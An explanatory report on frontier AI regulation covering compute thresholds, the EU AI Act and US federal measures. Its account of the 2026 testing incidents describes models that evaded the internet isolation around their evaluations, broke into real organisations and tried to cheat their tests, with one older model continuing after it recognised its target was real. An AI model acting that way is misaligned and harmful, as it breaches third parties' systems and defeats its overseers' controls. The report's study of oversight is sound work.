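# Early government action on frontier AI and the industry campaign against regulation

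## What is frontier AI, and what can a government do about it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model can write software, analyse documents and work on a computer for hours with little supervision. Since 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have begun making rules for the companies that build these models. Their main concern is severe harm from biological or chemical weapons made with a model's help, large cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A campaign against much of this regulation has also grown. The best-known group in it is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched in August 2025 to press for light federal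 rules in place of state laws.

Most definitions of "frontier" AI depend on how a model compares with others. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, include general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside checks on AI companies, includes models up to a year behind the best.

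These definitions describe the field well but are awkward to use in law. A company planning a training run needs to know whether a statute will cover the resulting model, but it can't know how its rivals' models will score by the time it finishes. Legislators have therefore settled on training compute, a number that a company can work out in advance.

### Training compute and what it measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defence of compute as a legal measure, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. They give the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform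 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Multiplying a language model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of the number of operations needed to train it. *UberWeb* (2026) calls this the standard approximation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The formula uses six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

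Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable models, once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3 used almost four times that amount. It used 38% of California's threshold, which is 10^26 FLOP. Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to pass California's threshold.

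The count depends on a model's design as well as its size. Trinity Large, another open model, has 400 billion parameters, nearly as many as Llama, but uses only 13 billion for each token. *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run of 17 trillion tokens, far below both thresholds.

### Why lawmakers use it, and what it misses

Compute thresholds are attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes this to how easily, if imperfectly, compute identifies potentially dangerous models. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler's rough 2024 figures put the hardware cost at about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations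 and about $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Compute's link to danger is looser. More compute tends to lower a model's "loss", its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is tight, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

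Critics point out that models can become more capable without a matching rise in the training compute that thresholds measure. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute each year. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other routes, drawn from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model answers. The last route matters a good deal now that models reason at length before they reply. The paper suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or samples many answers. None of the thresholds it surveys imposes any duty based on compute used after training. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further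 and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler answer that compute should serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notice to the government and a closer review of the model, and the precautions required should depend on the results of that review. That seems right, though the defence gets weaker as the duties triggered by the threshold get more expensive. Someone also has to keep adjusting the threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing some capable ones trained with less compute.

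Lawmakers have hedged against this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. It also counts compute from fine-tuning and later training, which Heim and Koessler had advised against as impractical. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains. A US executive order of June 2026 instead has security agencies decide which models it covers by testing the models' hacking ability.

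### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments have six main instruments for dealing with the companies that build frontier models. This section lists them in order of legal force, not usefulness. Officials may well learn more about a model from a test under a voluntary agreement than from a document that a company must publish by law.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to test its models, protect them from theft or publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. Nobody can enforce the promise itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive claims, and the National Law Review lists safety claims among those already covered by consumer protection law, but a company that drops a commitment faces little legal risk. California's legislators gave this weakness as a reason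 for their law, finding that the major developers had already adopted frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

Government testing by agreement goes further, because officials examine the model themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has signed agreements with developers to evaluate models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of access before they release a model to other trusted partners. A company can refuse, and no agency can punish it for doing so. But a law firm argues in a note on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

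The first step with legal force is a statute that makes companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Each company still chooses most of what its framework contains, so the law mainly turns the company's own promises into legal duties. *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings, similarly describes the law as an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

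A mandatory audit adds an outside check on whether the company did what it said. Illinois became the first US state to require one when its governor signed a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must meet requirements on competence and conflicts of interest. Here too, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. A fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

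A government can set up a standing regulator to supervise AI companies and fine them, as the EU has done with the AI Act. A provider whose model crosses the Act's systemic-risk threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers, and the Commission can fine them. This specialised office follows the companies continuously, whereas a state attorney general enforcing the American state laws has many other duties and typically steps in after something has gone wrong.

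Licensing is the strongest of the six. It bars a company from releasing a model until the government approves it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before it is sold. Neither the EU nor the United States requires this for frontier models. The White House considered something like it in the spring of 2026, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to drug approval. The order that followed in June states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

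### How governments came, went and came back

The first wave of government action came in 2023. In July, leading developers gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, and report how they protected the model from theft. In November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

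President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending the federal requirement to report large training runs. States then began to regulate frontier AI themselves, starting with California, which enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In December, Trump signed another executive order intended to halt state-by-state regulation.

Two sets of events in 2026 led governments to get involved again. On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic itself decided to limit access to 11 partner organisations,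 among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before such abilities spread. Within a month the White House was considering government clearance for new models, and the voluntary testing order followed in June. The note on Mondaq names Mythos and a comparable OpenAI model as the catalyst, which is consistent with the dates.

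The second shock came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had already broken into a real company's systems. During an internal test of their hacking skills, the models had got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion five days earlier without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were largely trying to cheat by looking for the answers to their test, and calls the episode a "warning shot". OpenAI also admits that an internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July had not learned of its significance.

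Anthropic reviewed its own records and published its findings on 30 July. In 141,006 test runs, it identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a different cause, a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left an internet connection open while the models' instructions described everything they could see as a simulation. One older model carried on even after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, told Reuters he suspected that other companies had missed incidents or kept quiet about them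 (*Claude AI hacked three companies during tests*, 2026).

Politicians took up the Hugging Face case at once, but some of their work on regulation predated OpenAI's disclosure of it. Illinois had enacted its audit law two weeks earlier. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure and cited the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models on a federal order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the incident and its aftermath, points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the intrusion. The bill would require incident reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test.

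## What can the European Union require of frontier developers, and how has it used its powers?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine companies that build general-purpose AI models. It could now enforce duties under the EU's AI Act that had already applied for a year.

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, such as GPT or Claude, while a system is a product that runs on a model, such as the ChatGPT app. Most of the Act concerns systems, especially "high-risk" ones used for purposes such as hiring, education and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and only the Commission enforces it, through its AI Office. The Act calls a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU a "provider", wherever the company is based.

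### Two tiers of duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, gives every provider four main duties. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must have a copyright policy, including a way to detect and respect notices in which publishers and artists reserve their rights. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The summary is the only one of these documents that the article requires the provider to publish.

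Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they release the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, and Article 55 gives them four further duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out in a chart:

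- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could pose
- track serious incidents, report them and deal with them
- protect the model adequately against theft and tampering

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

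The company does nearly all of this work itself, including running the evaluations and judging the results, and it releases the model without waiting for approval. The Act does not set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. But it does let the Commission examine whether the company's precautions are legally adequate, whereas California's SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own framework.

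Providers have longer, until August 2027, to make models that were on the EU market before August 2025 comply with the rules. The later deadline applies to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which came out in 2024.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and uses words such as "adequate", so companies can't be sure what the AI Office will accept. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, adds detail. Independent experts drafted it after several rounds of comment from companies, academics and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while a longer chapter on safety and security is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

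A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each new model by its release. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. A first report on a serious incident is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California allows fifteen days for most incidents.

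OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The European Commission says on its AI Act help desk that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

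Signing the Code does not change a company's duties, and Meta has the same ones under Articles 53 and 55 as the companies that signed. A signatory can point to the Code to demonstrate compliance, whereas a company that stays out must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office planned to work closely with providers, especially signatories, to help them comply during the first year. Signing does not give a company immunity, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, notes that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company is obeying the law.

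The Code does matter where it is more specific than the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, a report in the Portuguese newspaper ECO. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, and the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". The firm commitment to outside testing is in the Code, so a company that had not signed it could reasonably argue that its own staff could do the testing.

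### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The Omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's new powers did. Headlines about a delay to the AI Act refer to this law, which delays rules for high-risk systems but not for frontier models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
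| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The EU justified the delay by saying that the technical standards, and many of the national authorities meant to apply them, were not ready. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they only gave the EU more time.

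The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports no change to the timetable for general-purpose models' transparency, reporting or systemic-risk duties. The Omnibus's one substantive change for these models is to remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission can therefore no longer make the existing Code binding on companies that refused to sign it. It can still assess whether a code is adequate, and must publish the result.

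The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including ChatGPT and the Claude app. For these products, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and seal its offices. The AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company does not comply. The articles on models contain no comparable power to search premises.

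### From a question to a fine

The AI Office usually begins enforcement against a model provider with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it calls a first tool of choice. It held these talks throughout the year before it could fine anyone, and says it will use its formal powers where they aren't enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, from the same European Commission edition, it can demand the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores the request.

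*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance when an information request has not settled the matter or to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground is meant mainly for cases in which the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, has issued an alert. Officials or experts they appoint can request access through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, or by other technical means, including access to the source code. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before an evaluation.

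*Article 93*, also in the European Commission's edition, then lets the Commission ask a company to take measures to comply with the basic duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Recall is the EU's closest equivalent to a licensing power, but it applies only after release, and a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers would be very hard to recall.

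*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

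The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. According to a legal note on Mondaq, a well-supported complaint from such a business could give the office the factual basis for an inquiry.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August its AI Office sent two sets of formal requests. One, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Virkkunen, the office asked what protections the companies had in place, how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. Just before the powers took effect, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported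 that the office would probably turn first to safety problems common to all providers, which fits this request.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. These companies were asked to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Publishing the summary is among the simplest things the Act requires, but dozens of providers still hadn't done it after a year in which the duties applied without penalties.

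The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that it was "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic and took their incidents very seriously, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had briefed officials privately before disclosing the incidents publicly in July.

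Virkkunen had called a meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October, and at a summit in Dublin that month she confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The late-August safety requests covered the same subjects, so she may partly have been naming companies that had already received one. She was also blunter than before about the industry, arguing that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it shouldn't put it on the market. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes this remark and her suspicion that some of the warnings are marketing.

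In November the Commission followed up with more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the reports gave no overall picture. She said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This is a serious weakness of incident reporting in general. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a regulator that relies on their reports needs another way to find out what is missing.

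OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 5 December the Commission had announced no proceedings and had fined nobody under these rules. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report on the plan, described the proceedings as still to come.

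Bloomberg notes that a case could worsen relations with Washington, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The case would also face a legal obstacle.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The July incidents happened during companies' own tests, and the Act makes an exception for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, identifies two relevant provisions. Article 3(63) excludes models from the definition of a general-purpose model while a company uses them for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the Act's scope. The preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), adds that the company must comply once it places the model on the market.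 Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model that is still in testing.

A Commission official, however, told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase. The official said the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The text of the Act gives this reading only modest support. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company plans, with safeguards agreed in advance. If the duties begin only when a model escapes, they also begin too late for a proper risk assessment to prevent the escape. Still, the Commission would have a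 clear reason to want this reading, since otherwise a company could cause real damage in Europe with a model that no rule covers.

Bloomberg's sources describe another theory, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this theory because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission also says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything before release. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that a model in research is by definition not one yet.

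Whether the research exclusion applies may depend on which models were involved. It covers the period before release, so it gives little protection to a company that was testing a model already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models included Sol, the company's flagship. Internal use may also matter. Using a general-purpose model for purely internal work does not normally count as placing it on the market, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. If a developer had already used an unreleased model in its own product or service, the Commission could also argue that the model had been placed on the market.

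The Commission's case therefore looks strongest for models that were already available in the EU when the tests took place. The outcome is much less certain for a model that had never left the laboratory before it broke out, and the Court of Justice would probably have to decide.

### Staff and access to models

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, Stan reports. They are responsible for technical scrutiny of models from some of the best-funded companies in the world. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Supervision also needs lawyers and investigators, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

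The AI Office can call on the Scientific Panel for help, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Omnibus now also requires that the office receive "adequate resources", but it sets no amount and leaves the decision to the normal budget process. So far the office has mostly used its power to send companies letters, which takes the fewest staff because thirty companies can receive much the same letter. An evaluation under Article 92 needs staff who can run difficult tests on an unfamiliar model and tell whether the developer's own results are reliable.

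The Commission has also had trouble getting access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, which the company had withheld from general release, but still had no access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. When asked whether the Commission had actually requested access, Regnier avoided the question. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier had no details on how officials would keep such a model secure, which a developer could reasonably ask about.

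The Commission had no power to compel access during the negotiations, because it could not yet fine a provider for refusing an evaluation under Article 92. Since 2 August, a provider that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. That should make another long negotiation less likely when a model is on sale in Europe. Mythos is a harder case, because a developer that gives its strongest model only to chosen partners outside the EU could argue that it has not placed the model on the European market and that the AI Office has no right to test it.

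## What has the US federal government done?

Congress has passed no statute comparable to the one that gives the European Commission power over frontier developers, so the US federal government has relied on testing agreements, a presidential order and a pledge that company executives signed at the White House. Companies can legally refuse all of these. Export controls, an older body of law, are binding. In June 2026, an export-control letter led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide.

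### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, bringing the total to five companies.

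The agreements let officials test a model before and after its public release. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing that version shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards. The public version will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses. Staff from other agencies can join in, and some tests can take place in classified facilities.

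The centre has no statutory basis. The commerce secretary sets its instructions and could change them at any time. When NIST announced the 40 evaluations, it didn't name the models or give any findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests have changed or delayed a release.

CAISI's standing within the government is also uncertain. The May announcement called it the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the president's order four weeks later gave the leading role to other agencies and didn't mention CAISI. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls CAISI a "bit player" in the current debates and says Britain's equivalent is far larger and more powerful.

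### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after postponing an earlier ceremony, as Newsday (2026) reported. Much of the order is about defending the government's own computers. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix software flaws together. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers new models.

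Section 3 starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

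A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool, which is also why Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview in April.

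The 30 days in the order are the period before a model's release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Unlike training compute, the benchmark measures the dangerous ability directly, and developers can't train a model to pass tests they have never seen. But it lacks the predictability that made compute attractive to lawmakers, and it covers only hacking. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, so CAISI's agreements would be the main federal means of testing it.

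The order gives no agency the power to delay a model, sets no standard that models must meet, and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

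*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but argues that the benchmark is just what a workable mandatory system would need. That seems right, because if Congress later wanted to require approval for the riskiest models, the government would already have a way to identify them, at least where the risk is cyberattacks.

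### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with the industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents. Five weeks later the White House still hadn't published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say that one took place.

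The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. By early December there was no sign that the framework had been published.

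On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories range from the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but want to see the standards and how reviews work. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. The government has a good reason to hide the benchmark questions, but it is harder to see why national security would require hiding the steps of a review or the rules for choosing partners.

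At least one company, OpenAI, has been through a review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that it had submitted Astra, its first model to reach what it calls a "critical" level of hacking ability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying the review wasn't mandatory, "But we of course did it." He called the process productive, but the reports of his remarks include no results.

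### The White House Accord

The next federal step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, left out government testers. Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Despite its name, the accord is about today's frontier models. "Superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people, but on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

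The accord followed the summer's disclosures of break-ins by models during testing. By then Anthropic had reported a fourth case, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. In response, the accord calls for four layers of control inside each company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for them. The White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX this time.

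| Layer | What each company promises | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
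| External auditor | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

As of 5 December, none of these deadlines had arrived. None is a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all before an auditor had examined any model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency or certification, and doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they will be. Each company writes its own controls and picks its own auditor. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to show them to the government or the public.

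Banks and listed companies have long had to let outsiders check their controls, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. If the AI companies keep to the accord, their outside audits could begin a year before Illinois requires them.

Sanger compares the accord with the promises that many of the same companies made to Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, says the Biden White House knew they wouldn't be enough and so followed them with an executive order. Sanger thinks the new accord goes further in one respect, by committing companies to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. That reading seems generous, because The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that mentions only an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The quoted wording also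 includes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

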